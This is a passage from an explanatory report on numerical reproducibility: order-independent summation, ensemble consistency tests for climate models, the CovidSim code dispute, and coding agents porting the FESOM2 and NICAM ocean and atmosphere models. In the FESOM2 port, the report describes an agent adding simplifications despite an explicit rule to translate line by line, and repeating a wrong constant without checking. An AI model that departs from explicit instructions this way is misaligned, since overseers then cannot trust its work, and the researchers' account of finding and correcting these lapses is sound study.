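The strict setting makes the order of addition irrelevant. It divides the range of possible sizes into bins with fixed boundaries and splits each number among them. In decimal terms, it might split 20.481596 into 20, 0.481 and 0.000596, and keep a separate total for each kind of piece. Within a bin, every piece is a whole multiple of the same small unit, so the computer can add the pieces without rounding and get the same total in any order. It then combines the bin totals in a fixed order. It drops anything too small for the lowest bin, but it drops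 the same digits whatever the order. NVIDIA uses three bins by default, and using more would make the sum more accurate but slower.

Another approach is to keep every digit of a sum and round only once, at the end. Yang and colleagues note that an accumulator 2,098 bits wide can hold any sum of double-precision numbers exactly. Any machine that computes the correctly rounded answer gets the same bits, because that answer is unique. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary addition, and Rhyner and colleagues cite an exact method for multiplying matrices that ran up to 16 times slower.

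The paper's own system, CertiSum, avoids most of that slowdown for the 4-bit numbers that some language models use in training. It first runs a quick test of whether ordinary addition was exact, and uses the slow method only where the test fails or is not worth running. In a 200-step training run, it produced identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. It made each training step 11.8% to 60.5% slower on larger inputs and up to 77.3% slower on smaller ones. These figures are for very low-precision arithmetic and may not apply to a double-precision sum.

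Compensated summation, which Python's newer `sum` uses, is more accurate than a plain loop but doesn't guarantee identical bits. Hallman and Ipsen's analysis puts the worst error for the ten million readings at about 0.00000007, however many additions the first reading passes through, but adding the readings in a different order can still give a neighbouring number after rounding. *Dekker's floating point number system and compensated summation algorithms* (2026) explains that tracking rounding errors often adds little time, because the processor can do the extra arithmetic while waiting for data.

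Sometimes the simplest solution is to avoid floating point. If every sensor reading is a whole number of thousandths, the agent can add the thousandths as integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so it gives the same bits in any order. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their image-recognition model to 8-bit integers, the two sets of routines that had disagreed on every image agreed on all of them. They warn that some Intel-type processors clip intermediate sums that grow too large, which can bring the differences back.

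Switching to a method that doesn't depend on order usually changes the digits once, but later changes of order won't affect them.

### Why want identical bits if nobody needs the last digit?

He and colleagues compare bits after edits that should change nothing, because this helps find mistakes. In the running example, the agent could first rename the variable and fix the crash, check that the bits match, and then switch to the library routine, which is the only step where the comparison needs a tolerance.

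A tolerance can hide real errors. The mistyped calibration offset in the earlier example moved the total by 0.081, which is less than the 0.23 that worst-case rounding could produce in a plain loop. Someone who used that bound as a tolerance would have accepted the wrong constant. A bit-for-bit comparison would have caught it. Rhyner and colleagues argue similarly that in GPU code, variation between runs is hard to tell apart from programming errors, and tests loose enough to allow for that variation may pass many incorrect routines.

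Exact comparison also makes it easier to find which version introduced a mistake. If every version should give the same bits, the agent can use `git bisect` to search the saved versions for the first one that doesn't. The agent should first run the old version twice, because if those two runs differ, a mismatch with the new version doesn't show that the edit changed the result.

Keeping the exact bits can make code slower, and the original loop is close to the worst case. Each addition has to wait for the one before, so extra processors can't help. A balanced tree of pairs needs just as many additions, but its longest chain is only 24 steps instead of almost ten million. An agent that must keep the loop's exact bits can still speed up reading the file, but it can do little to speed up the sum. Library settings for reproducible results can also slow code down. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility*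 offers identical bits only "under certain circumstances", and Yang and colleagues report Intel's warning that fixing the choice of instructions can more than halve the speed.

In some simulations, a fixed order isn't practical. Many existing recipes for modeling exploding stars in a galaxy give different results depending on which star the program handles first, according to He and colleagues. One processor can take the stars in order, but they judged this "either impossible or prohibitively expensive" across many GPUs. The order would matter in these recipes even without rounding, so an agent should not assume that every difference caused by order is harmless.

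Matching outputs can also be misleading. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tried to compare two sets of routines, but the software had silently used the same set both times, so the outputs would have matched however different the sets were. An agent that gets identical bits from a supposedly rewritten calculation should check that the new code ran.

Code can also produce the same bits on every run and still be wrong. Yang and colleagues found a cuBLAS bug that leaves the last few terms out of some long sums. They multiplied two matrices filled with ones, so every entry of the product should have equalled the number of terms. For 8,648 terms, the library returned 8,640, because it had divided the work into nine equal blocks of 960 and omitted the remainder. Comparing runs would never reveal this bug, since the same eight terms are missing every time.

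On the same GPU, an older version of the library adds 8,648 terms correctly but loses eight terms when adding 57,608. The newer version adds all 57,608. If a user upgraded the library and then asked an agent to restore the original bits of the longer sum, the agent would have to reproduce the error. The matrices of ones exposed the bug because Yang and colleagues knew the right answer in advance, and an agent can often build a similar test.

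## How do scientists decide that a changed simulation is still the same model?

Adding the readings in a different order changes only the last digits of the summing program's total, but the same kind of change in a climate model can move a storm to another continent. The model calculates each state of the atmosphere from the previous one, so a tiny difference can grow until two runs have unrelated weather. A tolerance on individual values then can't distinguish a harmless rounding change from a serious bug, because both can produce runs that disagree completely. Climate scientists instead compare the average and spread of results over many runs.

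### How a last-digit difference becomes different weather

*A new and inexpensive non-bit-for-bit solution reproducibility test* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes how tiny temperature differences grow in the atmosphere model of the Community Earth System Model (CESM). The paper compares pairs of simulations whose starting temperatures differed by about 10⁻¹⁴ of a degree. When the simulations included only the equations for air flow, the difference was still about 10⁻¹² of a degree after two simulated days. When they also included clouds, radiation and the land surface, it could reach a tenth of a degree within a few half-hour steps.

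Much of the growth comes from ordinary features of the code. Dividing by a very small number magnifies a difference. An `if` statement can send two nearly identical runs down different branches, for example when one run is just humid enough to form a cloud and the other is not. One version of the model also seeded its random number generator from the last digits of the air pressure, so a rounding difference there produced entirely different random numbers.

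Small differences also grow in ocean models, but more slowly. In *Ensuring Statistical Reproducibility of Ocean Model Simulations*, Mahajan ran an ocean model 150 times with differences of up to one part in 10¹⁴ in the starting temperatures. The differences grew by orders of magnitude in the first few days, and after about a year the runs were independent of one another.

For years, CESM's developers checked a move to a new computer by running a long simulation on it, typically of 400 years. They compared the results with the same simulation on a trusted machine and asked a senior climate scientist to approve them. Averages over 400 years vary much less than one year's weather, but they still differ slightly between two correct runs. A single run on each machine doesn't show how large that difference normally is, so the scientist had to judge it from experience. Wan and colleagues call this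 "Subjective Independent Examination and Verification by Experts", or SIEVE, and suspect that it is the most common method in modelling groups.

### Three kinds of change

Kennedy, Caldwell and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit*, sort code changes by their effect on E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model:

1. The output stays bit-for-bit identical.
2. The numbers change, but the climate is statistically the same.
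3. The numbers change and so does the climate.

Only a change in the simulated climate needs an extensive review. But E3SM had no reliable way to tell whether different numbers meant a different climate, so its developers had to review every change that altered any bit of the output just as extensively. This took a lot of time and often depended on expert opinion. Wan, Zhang and colleagues had noted earlier, in *Non-bit-for-bit solution reproducibility*, that the model, then called ACME, lacked tests for this purpose in its test suite.

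Even routine work, such as making a loop faster, could need the same review as a new theory of clouds. CESM had a similar problem. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) reports that the lack of a simple measure limited developers' ability to make performance improvements that changed the output's bits.

### The ensemble consistency test

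Baker and colleagues replaced the 400-year comparison with a test of whether a few runs of the changed model look like runs of the accepted one. It works as follows:

1. Run the accepted version 151 times on a trusted machine, for one simulated year each. The runs form an ensemble, which means that they differ only in tiny random changes to the starting temperatures.
2. Reduce each of 120 output variables to one number per run, its average over the globe and the year. Subtract the ensemble's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that variables in different units become comparable.
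3. Calculate the principal components of these numbers. Each component is a weighted sum of all 120 variables, with weights that make the components uncorrelated across the ensemble. Keep the 50 that account for the most variation.
4. Run the changed version three times, and use the same weights to give each run a score on each component.
5. Count a score as out of range if it is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean. The changed version fails if at least three components are each out of range in at least two of the three runs.

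The test uses components because many climate variables move together. Baker and colleagues found that 52 of the 120 variables were highly correlated, so one unusual cloud pattern could push many of them out of range at once. The components can also reveal unusual combinations of values that may each be normal alone. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heavy rain with no clouds.

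The rule in the last step keeps false alarms rare. If the scores follow a normal distribution, each has about a 4.6% chance of being out of range in a given run. Any given component has about a 0.6% chance of being out of range in at least two of three runs, and the chance that this happens to three or more of 50 independent components is about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues chose the rule by simulation and put its false-alarm rate at 0.5%.

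They then tested it on changes whose effects they thought they knew. Five changes that should affect only rounding, such as turning off compiler optimisation, all passed. Of 11 changes to physical settings, 10 failed, with 9 to 45 components out of range. The exception was a change to horizontal diffusion, which smooths out small-scale motion. It mainly affects extremes such as heavy rain, which hardly show up in a global annual average.

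The test also found real bugs. In an early trial, a new version of CESM failed on the supercomputer Mira and passed everywhere else. Mira stored the bytes of each number in the opposite order from the other machines, and developers eventually found an error in the cloud code that appeared only on machines with that byte order. Later, a new sea-ice model that was not supposed to change the climate failed with 19 or 20 components out of range, and the investigation turned up several errors.

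Other failures were harder to interpret. Three of nine standard machine set-ups failed narrowly, with four or five components out of range. Baker and colleagues repeated the test on two of these machines, using eight sets of runs and four different ensembles, and got both passes and failures. One possible reason is that 151 runs from one machine and one compiler don't include all the variation that scientists would accept. A follow-up study proposed 453 runs from several compilers.

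The current version of the test takes much less computing because its runs last only nine time steps, or 4.5 simulated hours. Runs this short are enough because the tiny starting differences spread through the atmosphere quickly. Price-Broncucia and colleagues point out that a failure shows that two versions of the model differ, but not which one is correct. The new version may be closer to the real physics, and "the original" is only the version that the developers had accepted.

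### Testing before the runs diverge

Wan and colleagues instead compared runs before chaos had time to separate them. A simulation that moves in steps has an error that usually shrinks as the steps get shorter, and their test uses this known error as a yardstick.

They first run the accepted version with one-second steps and treat the result as the reference. They then run it with two-second steps and measure its distance from the reference, as a root-mean-square difference over all the grid points. Finally, they run the changed version with two-second steps and measure its distance from the same reference:

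Δ = distance(changed version, reference) − distance(accepted version, reference)

Δ should be close to zero if both versions solve the same equations, and positive if the changed version solves different ones, because it then approaches a different solution. Wan and colleagues repeat the comparison from several starting states and use a t-test, a standard test of averages, to check whether the mean of Δ is above zero. They do this for ten variables, separately over land and sea.

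All 11 changes to physical settings failed this test, including the change to horizontal diffusion that had passed the CESM test. One version of Intel's compiler passed both tests at its normal optimisation level and failed both at a more aggressive one.

| | Ensemble consistency test of 2015 | Time-step convergence test |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each run | One simulated year | A few simulated minutes |
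| What it compares | Global annual averages of 120 variables | Ten variables at every grid point |
| Change to horizontal diffusion | Passed | Failed |
| What it can miss | Local changes and extremes that leave the averages alone | Errors in values that the model only reports, and effects that take longer to appear |

The convergence test would miss a bug in the calculation of a value that the model only reports, such as the day's highest temperature, because that value doesn't affect the rest of the simulation. The test can also fail a version that produces the same climate, because it detects changes in the solution over a few minutes, and some of these may have no measurable effect on a year's averages.

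### Thirty runs against thirty

E3SM also uses a longer test that compares two ensembles of runs. *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction* (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2026) describes the test and proposes an improvement. Every night, E3SM's developers run the current version 30 times on a very coarse grid, for 14 simulated months each, and compare the results with 30 runs of the accepted version. They discard the first two months and calculate global annual averages for 120 variables. For each variable, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distributions of the 30 old and 30 new values.

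With 120 variables and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about six should appear different by chance. The older method therefore allows a certain number of differences before it fails a version. Because the variables are correlated, the developers had to estimate that number from large ensembles. It fell from 13 to 11 when Kelleher and Mahajan recalculated it for a newer version of the model.

Their replacement uses a correction by the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were really the same. The method sorts the 120 p-values from smallest to largest and fails the new version if, for any position *i* in the list,

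p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × *i* / 120

One variable with a p-value below about 0.0004 is enough, as are two below about 0.0008, and so on. The limit no longer has to be estimated for each new version of the model. The ensembles for that estimate took about 3,700 node-hours (a node is one computer in a cluster), while 30 test runs take about 53.

To measure false alarms, Kelleher and Mahajan looked at 53 nights on which separate checks had shown that the model was still bit-for-bit identical to the accepted version, so any failure was a false alarm. The old method failed four times (7.5%) and the new one once (1.9%). These counts are too small to establish that the new method is better, but it also had a lower false-alarm rate in repeated sampling from larger ensembles (3.2% against 4.6%).

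Both methods detected two bugs in changes that developers had expected to alter the bits but not the simulated climate. One change, to chemical reactions in cloud water, affected how clouds interact with airborne particles, and therefore how much energy the atmosphere absorbs. The other raised ozone levels in the lower atmosphere. The developers reverted both changes and later reworked them so that the simulated climate stayed the same.

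### Why a pass does not prove that two models are the same

These statistical tests assume that the two versions are the same and check for evidence that they differ. Too few runs can't provide much evidence either way. With only two runs of each version, the new version could never fail the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level. Even the most extreme result, with both new values higher than both old ones or both lower, would happen by chance one time in three.

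Passing a test means little unless we know the test's power, its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Kelleher and Mahajan measured their test's power by deliberately changing physical settings and counting how often the test detected the change.

| Setting | Size of the change | How often the new method detected it |
|---|---|---|
| A constant in the cloud and turbulence code | 1% | 3–4% |
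| The same constant | 5% | More than 90% |
| Drag from air flowing over mountains | 10% | About 8% |
| The same drag | 40% | More than 90% |

The test was no more likely to flag a 1% change in the cloud constant than no change. Kelleher and Mahajan suggest that developers read a pass as a sign that the effect is probably smaller than that of a 5% change in this constant. That is more informative than "the climate is the same" because it lets a scientist decide whether a difference of that size would matter. They measured the test's power on the coarse grid, which nobody uses for real climate research. In their only comparison at a standard resolution, the test detected the 5% change.

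We can also express a difference in a way that doesn't depend on the model's settings. Cohen's effect size divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the runs:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / σ

If results are normally distributed, comparing the averages of two versions takes about 16/d² runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level. That is 16 runs of each version for a difference of one standard deviation, 64 for half a standard deviation, and 400 for a fifth.

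*Replicability in Earth System Models* (Keller, Alerany Solé and Acosta, 2025) uses effect sizes to design a test for climate models that run on different computers. Each run simulates several decades. For each variable, the test scores a run by comparing its map of long-term averages with observations. Comparing maps preserves regional differences that could cancel out in a global average. The test compares the scores of the two ensembles of runs in several ways, with four statistical tests, and reports a difference if any combination gives a p-value below 0.05.

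Giving the test so many chances to find a difference increases false alarms. In a trial with artificial data, each statistical test had a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less, but the rate for all four together reached 9%. The t-test alone detected real differences about as well as all four together. Keller and colleagues suggest that one differing variable is enough to reject a new computer. Under that rule, checking many variables will raise the false-alarm rate further unless the test also corrects for their number, as Kelleher and Mahajan's does.

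Keller and colleagues used 100 existing CESM runs from a single supercomputer to decide how large a difference should count as a different climate. Half of the runs used slightly different data on emissions from fires between 1997 and 2014. For 1960 to 1989, when both halves had the same emissions, the median effect size across the map was between 0.11 and 0.16, depending on the variable, so they proposed a threshold of 0.2. Two random groups of 50 runs from the same population would have a median effect size of about 0.13 by chance. The threshold therefore partly reflects the number of runs, and a larger ensemble could justify a lower one.

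For 1990 to 2014, when the emissions differed for most of the period, the test detected a change in 6 of 13 variables, including every variable with a median effect size above 0.3 on the map. It missed a difference in sea-level pressure that Keller and colleagues judged to be real, where the effect size was between 0.2 and 0.3. With two groups of 20 runs that started from different ocean states, the test detected only effects above about 0.35.

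The scores often differ more than the maps do, which is why 50 runs could detect such small effects. For sea-surface temperature, an effect of about 0.3 on the map became 0.78 in the combined score. Keller and colleagues conclude that detecting an effect of 0.4 in the scores with 80% confidence takes more than 100 runs, which agrees with the formula. They also give a lower figure of 50 runs, but it comes from grouping trials by the difference measured in each sample. If the true effect is 0.4, the measured effect will be smaller about half the time, so the chance of detecting it with 50 runs is closer to 50%.

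The statistical power a test needs depends on what the model is for. Keller and colleagues distinguish an acceptable climate, which may be enough during development, from a comparable one. If scientists run a high-emissions future on one supercomputer and a low-emissions future on another, even a small difference caused by the machines could look like an effect of the emissions.

An agent that changes a climate model and passes one of these tests should report the smallest effect the test could have detected. If the agent restores the old code instead, one short run is enough to check it against a stored result, because CESM should produce bit-for-bit identical output on the same machine with the same settings and number of processors.

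### The CovidSim dispute

Some simulations also vary because they use random numbers on purpose. CovidSim, an epidemic model from Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London, simulates individual people and decides partly at random who infects whom. Its random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Runs with different seeds should differ, but runs with the same seed and settings should match as long as the program also fixes the order in which its parallel threads run.

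The group used the model for its Report 9 of 16 March 2020, which projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody acted to slow the epidemic. The group published the code in late April, after programmers had cleaned it up. In May, a software engineer using the pseudonym Sue Denim attacked the code in *Code Review of Ferguson's Model*, on the website Lockdown Sceptics. Denim's main example was a bug report from researchers at the University of Edinburgh. They had switched on an option meant only to make the program load its data faster, and the number of deaths predicted after 80 days changed by about 80,000. Denim also criticised the lack of automated tests and argued that nobody should rely on the model's results.

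Imperial's developers replied that the model was random and that users should average many runs. Randomness explains why runs with different seeds differ, but not why a loading option should affect the results. Averaging also wouldn't remove a bug that biased every run in the same direction.

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then checked the code as part of CODECHECK, a project that tests whether a study's code reproduces its results. He reproduced the main findings of Report 9 with small numerical differences. Imperial had not released the March version, so he used the cleaned-up code and could not show that the two versions were identical. CODECHECK also doesn't assess whether a model's assumptions are right.

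The complaints about missing tests, late publication and poor repeatability were justified, but the claim that these faults made the results worthless was not. Rice and colleagues (2020) also replicated the Report 9 analysis in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. They found that the model would have forecast the first wave well if it had assumed that each infected person initially infects about 3.5 others, instead of Report 9's main estimate of 2.4.

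The choice of inputs was a more serious problem than the differences between runs. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling et al., 2021) found that the results depended mostly on 19 of the model's 940 inputs, and that the model could magnify uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300%. Making every run bit-for-bit identical would not have reduced that uncertainty.

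## What standard of sameness worked when coding agents ported climate models?

In 2026 several research groups used coding agents to port climate models, rewriting them in another programming language or for different hardware. A port raises the same basic problem as a revert, because the new program has to do what the original did, and someone has to decide how closely the results must match. The best-documented project used a different standard for each of three steps. Its instructions about the source code were much stricter than its requirements for the output.

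### Three standards for one ocean model

FESOM2 simulates the world's oceans and sea ice, and is part of the climate model of Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute. In *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026) describe directing Claude Code to port about 74,000 lines of FESOM2's Fortran to Kokkos, a C++ library that lets the same source code run on ordinary processors and GPUs.

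The researchers had the agent translate the Fortran into C first and then move the C to Kokkos, with a separate test for each step. Translating directly from Fortran to Kokkos could introduce mistakes in the calculations or in how they were divided among processors, and the two kinds would be hard to tell apart.

| Step | Standard | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Fortran to C | Same statistics over five simulated years | Five-year averages at the sea surface differ by 0.006 °C and 0.002 salinity units (root mean square) |
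| C to Kokkos, on ordinary processors | Identical bits | No difference in any saved field over a simulated year of 17,280 steps |
| Kokkos on a GPU | Statistically close to the C version | Average sea-surface temperature over a year differs by 0.0001 °C |

The first step changed both the language and the compiler, so even a perfect translation could round numbers differently, and the simulated ocean would then magnify the differences. A bit-for-bit test would therefore have rejected good translations as well as bad ones. Over the five years, the surface cooled by about 0.13 °C in both versions, with a difference of less than 0.001 °C. Below 700 metres, the average temperatures were statistically indistinguishable.

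This evidence is weaker than an ensemble test, because the team compared one run of each version and had no measure of how much two correct runs would differ. Sea-ice velocity agreed least, with a correlation of about 0.92. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain this, because the GPU and C versions differ only in rounding and the order of addition, and their ice velocities still had a correlation of 0.9998 after a year. A real difference may remain between the C and Fortran versions, although Koldunov and colleagues don't identify one.

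The second step kept the same compiler and the same order of arithmetic, so any changed bit pointed to a mistake. The team kept the old C version of every routine that the agent moved to Kokkos. An optional check ran both versions on the same data during a simulation and required the largest difference to be exactly zero. The whole model then had to match too, and it did, so the five-year results for the C version also applied to the Kokkos version on ordinary processors. The match holds only if both versions divide the ocean among the same number of processes.

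Results on a GPU again could not be bit-for-bit identical, because the order of addition varies and the GPU has its own exponential and logarithm functions. The team measured the differences these normally cause, about 10⁻³ for temperature and 10⁻⁴ for velocity, and checked a 20-step run for anything much larger before accepting each change. In one case, a CPU routine was reading an outdated copy of the water's velocity, and the error grew to about 0.4, hundreds of times the normal level. The bug had gone unnoticed for several versions because the small ocean used for quick tests had no sea ice.

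### Literal source, inexact output

Koldunov and colleagues told the agent to translate line by line and never to simplify or improve anything. The agent could make only mechanical changes, such as counting array positions from zero instead of one, storing arrays in C's order, and passing shared variables explicitly.

The rule came from a failed attempt. The lead author, Nikolay Koldunov, had tried the port before, and small improvements had piled up until the model no longer worked properly:

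- A simplified formula for how seawater expands with temperature and salinity gave the wrong depth for the ocean's surface layer.
- A formula that replaced a lookup table gave mixing rates of the wrong size.
- Dividing by a ratio of volumes, where the Fortran multiplied by a ratio of areas, left the pattern of the mesh visible in the simulated water.

Each change produced plausible output, and finding the cause took weeks. Under the literal rule, the team no longer had to ask whether a difference in behaviour might be an improvement. When the new port became unstable with 1,800-second time steps, the fault had to be in the translation, because the Fortran ran stably at that setting. The team traced it to two coefficients that the port calculated only for each process's own points. The Fortran also calculated them for the copies each process keeps of its neighbours' border points.

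Telling the agent to be literal did not guarantee a literal translation. The costliest mistake was in the method that advances the ocean from one step to the next:

new state = current state + Δt × [(1.5 + ε) × current rate of change − (0.5 + ε) × previous rate of change]

The small number ε damps oscillations that would otherwise slowly grow. It is 0.1 in the Fortran, but the port used 10⁻⁹, which is too small to have any real effect. For a simple oscillation, the undamped growth rate rises with the cube of the time step, so it is about 47 times higher with steps of 1,800 seconds than with steps of 500. Short tests with short steps did not reveal the problem. With the full step, the simulation became unstable in the central Arctic after about 110 simulated days.

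The search took several working sessions because a comment in the code had the wrong value and the agent had repeated it without checking. The team then added a rule that any statement about a constant in the Fortran must include the file, the line and the value written there. A reviewer can check whether the agent followed this rule in seconds, which isn't true of a general instruction to be faithful.

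The early port also contained two simplifications despite the rule. One blurred sharp boundaries between water masses and made the salinity wrong near river mouths. The other put all the sun's heat into the top layer of the ocean. The team found both by comparing the port's results with those of the Fortran code, then had the agent port the original methods. Their one deliberate exception to the rule was the code that writes output files, which they redesigned.

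Being literal about the source is a separate requirement from producing identical output. A project can ask for either one without the other:

| | Output must match bit for bit | Output may differ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Source must stay literal | Moving the C code to Kokkos | Translating Fortran to C |
| Source may be restructured | Speeding up the Kokkos code | The LAFT study, described below |

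Requiring bit-identical output doesn't have to rule out large changes to the code. The first complete GPU version was 3.8 times slower than the CPU version. The agent kept more data on the GPU and rearranged loops so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring memory, which cut the time per step on the largest ocean mesh from 16.3 to 1.27 seconds. After every change, the same source still had to reproduce the original output bit for bit on a CPU.

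The same combinations are possible with the summing program. A user who says "keep it exactly the same" might want the old loop copied into C line by line and not mind if the last digit of the total changes, or might accept any code that reproduces the published total exactly.

### A second port without the intermediate step

In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026), Claude Code translated NICAM, a Japanese model of the global atmosphere, from Fortran to Kokkos without an intermediate C version. The agent worked through about 140,000 lines of Fortran and wrote about 35,000 lines of C++. It kept the model's broad organisation but not its line-by-line structure, and it merged some neighbouring calculations to make them faster.

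No stage of this port had to match bit for bit. Ren and colleagues used three other checks:

1. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the Fortran routines, gave each new routine the same inputs, and normally accepted a relative error of up to 10⁻¹³ or an absolute error of up to 10⁻¹². Many results agreed to about 10⁻¹⁵.
2. At each milestone, they ran the model for 30 or 60 time steps and compared its fields and its energy and mass budgets with the Fortran's.
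3. When the port was complete, they ran each version 100 times for ten simulated days. Both versions started from the same 100 states, which differed by at most 10⁻¹⁰ of a degree from the unperturbed one.

The short runs exposed a mistake that the routine tests could not. All the physics routines had passed, but in a combined run the infrared radiation reaching the ground was consistently wrong because the port lacked the step that calculates surface temperature at startup. The routine tests had taken that temperature from the Fortran's records, so they didn't need the missing code. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine, 2026) reports a similar problem in a land-surface model. The agents in that project tested each module separately, and combining the modules then revealed arrays whose shapes or numbering did not match.

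For the final check, Ren and colleagues summarised 59 quantities over the second half of each run and scored each one by its distance from the Fortran average:

z = (value in one Kokkos run − Fortran average) / Fortran standard deviation

They scored each Fortran run against the other 99 in the same way. In both ensembles, 95.3% of the scores were between −2 and 2, close to the 95.4% expected from a normal distribution.

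That percentage is a weak test by itself. If one of the 59 quantities were off by a full standard deviation, the overall share would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. If all 59 were off by 0.4 standard deviations, the share would still be about 93.7%. The charts for individual quantities are better evidence, and they show the two sets of runs largely overlapping. But Ren and colleagues set no pass mark and did not introduce deliberate errors to see how large a fault must be for their test to detect it.

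Ten days is also too short to reveal slow errors. In *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used agents to make a Python version of FESOM2 from an extended form of the C port. They set the tolerance for each routine according to its arithmetic. Routines that treat each point separately had to agree to about 10⁻¹⁵, and routines that add numbers in a new order to about 10⁻¹². An early version still leaked fresh water, which appeared only as a slow drift in salinity over decades. Since every routine had passed its test, the team looked for the fault in the connections between routines, and found it by checking which of the model's budgets did not balance.

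After the repair, average sea-surface temperatures in the Python version and the original Fortran differed by 0.004 °C over 62 simulated years, while each version differed from observations by 0.61 °C. This comparison also tests the C version indirectly, because a mistake copied from the C into the Python would have shown up as a difference from the Fortran.

Errors can also depend on the simulated date. In *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) rewrote a land-surface model in Python, though they don't say whether an agent did the work. Mistakes in some totals that the model updates once a year appeared only after the first simulated year. A check therefore needs to run at least as long as the slowest process the port could have broken.

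### When a restructured translation is just as accurate

LAFT is a system that translates Fortran weather and climate code into JAX, a Python library that can run on GPUs. Its results support a looser rule about source code. In *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX*, Linck, Dennis and colleagues (2026) tested LAFT on the Kessler scheme, a small calculation of how cloud water turns into rain. They had four language models translate the scheme and allowed the models to restructure the code.

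They based the tolerance on how much the original program disagrees with itself. They compiled the same Fortran in 22 ways, with different compilers and settings, and got 15 different sets of output from identical inputs. For each output variable, they then accepted a translation if

largest difference from the Fortran reference ≤ largest difference between any two Fortran builds

All four translations passed. Their worst errors were between 42% and 87% of the allowed difference, depending on the variable. For temperature, the builds differed by up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ degrees and the translations by up to 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Basing the tolerance on differences between builds is sensible because scientists already accept differences caused by changing compilers. The result applies only to the tested inputs and a single call of the scheme, since rounding differences would grow over a longer simulation.

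The translations differed widely in speed. With a million columns of air, the fastest took 0.15 seconds on a GPU, while the Fortran took 54.5 seconds on one processor core. The fastest translation handled all the columns together and replaced many separate updates with operations on whole arrays. Another translation, from the model Qwen2.5-32B, was just as accurate but kept the original structure, a loop that processed one column after another. This made it more than ten times slower than the Fortran. With 10,000 columns, it took 6.3 seconds on the GPU, while the Fortran took half a second.

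Ren and colleagues saw a related problem in NICAM. Its Fortran contained instructions for Fujitsu's compiler, and the agent responded by adding code to fetch data in advance. Those instructions had nothing to do with the model's physics, so the team removed the added code.

The FESOM2 and LAFT results are compatible. The literal rule helps most when tests are slow or incomplete, because it prevents changes that the tests might miss. The Kessler scheme has a complete reference result for every output, and a test takes moments, so the agent can restructure freely and find out at once if it broke something. Koldunov and colleagues considered it often impractical to test routines separately in a large model full of shared variables, and some of their mistakes took months of simulated time to appear.

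### How much depended on the experts?

Specialists in the models directed both large ports. The FESOM2 team set the strategy, reviewed plans and changes, and recognised physical errors that the tests had detected but not explained. Ren and colleagues sent their agent 797 instructions over 23 active days. They didn't record their working hours, but they report that the agent wrote code faster than they could review it. An agent working for someone who doesn't know the original program would have much less help.

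Sometimes only an expert can decide whether a failed test matters. In *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026) used an agent to move a storm model to GPUs and allowed a relative error of up to 10⁻⁵ in each value of a routine's output. Five of the 162 routines exceeded that limit. In one, the CPU calculated a temperature of 233.16002 kelvin and the GPU calculated 233.16000, the next number down at that precision. The model applies a heat correction at or below 233.16, so only the GPU applied it. The model's developers examined all five cases and accepted them as harmless for the storm being simulated.

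Nobody has yet run one of these ports both with and without the literal rule. Koldunov's failed attempt is the closest comparison, but the successful port also had the intermediate C version and much more thorough tests, so we can't tell how much the rule contributed. The NICAM port succeeded without a C version, but it used a newer language model on code that Ren and colleagues describe as unusually well organised. Koldunov and colleagues call their own work a "worked example" and suggest repeating it by different routes and with several language models.

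Hoshino and colleagues ran a small comparison of ways to keep an agent to its rules. The task was to build tests for 15 routines, with a fresh session after every 30 minutes of work. In five runs, the agent received the full rules only in the first session and afterwards relied on its own progress notes. Three of these runs finished the task, and one followed all the required procedures. In five other runs, the rules stayed available in files throughout. All five finished, and four followed the procedures. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. In one of the failures, the progress notes left out what to do after a failed data recording, and the agent spent the rest of the run repairing a routine that was not broken.

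## When does machine learning need identical bits?

Training a neural network magnifies rounding differences much as running a climate model does, and researchers in both fields usually compare averages over several runs. That is enough for most purposes, but some jobs need identical bits because two programs have to agree on the same number or because someone has to check a calculation by repeating it.

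### Random seeds and the one-bit experiment

Training a network starts from random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and usually goes through the data in random order. A seed fixes these random choices. Researchers often train the same network with several seeds and report the average and standard deviation of the results. For example, *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of how well coding agents can improve language models, reports averages over three seeds. Most of the standard deviations are between one and three percentage points, but one is 6.9.

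The spread in scores between training runs varies a lot between projects. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three training runs of a model with three billion weights had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found much larger differences across eight seeds in models less than half that size, even when every run used the same data in the same order. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining a model moved its score about twice as much as drawing a different set of 1,000 test questions would.

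In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce this kind of spread. They trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the data, varying only that source. In another 100 runs, they changed one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest change the number format allows.

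| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagree |
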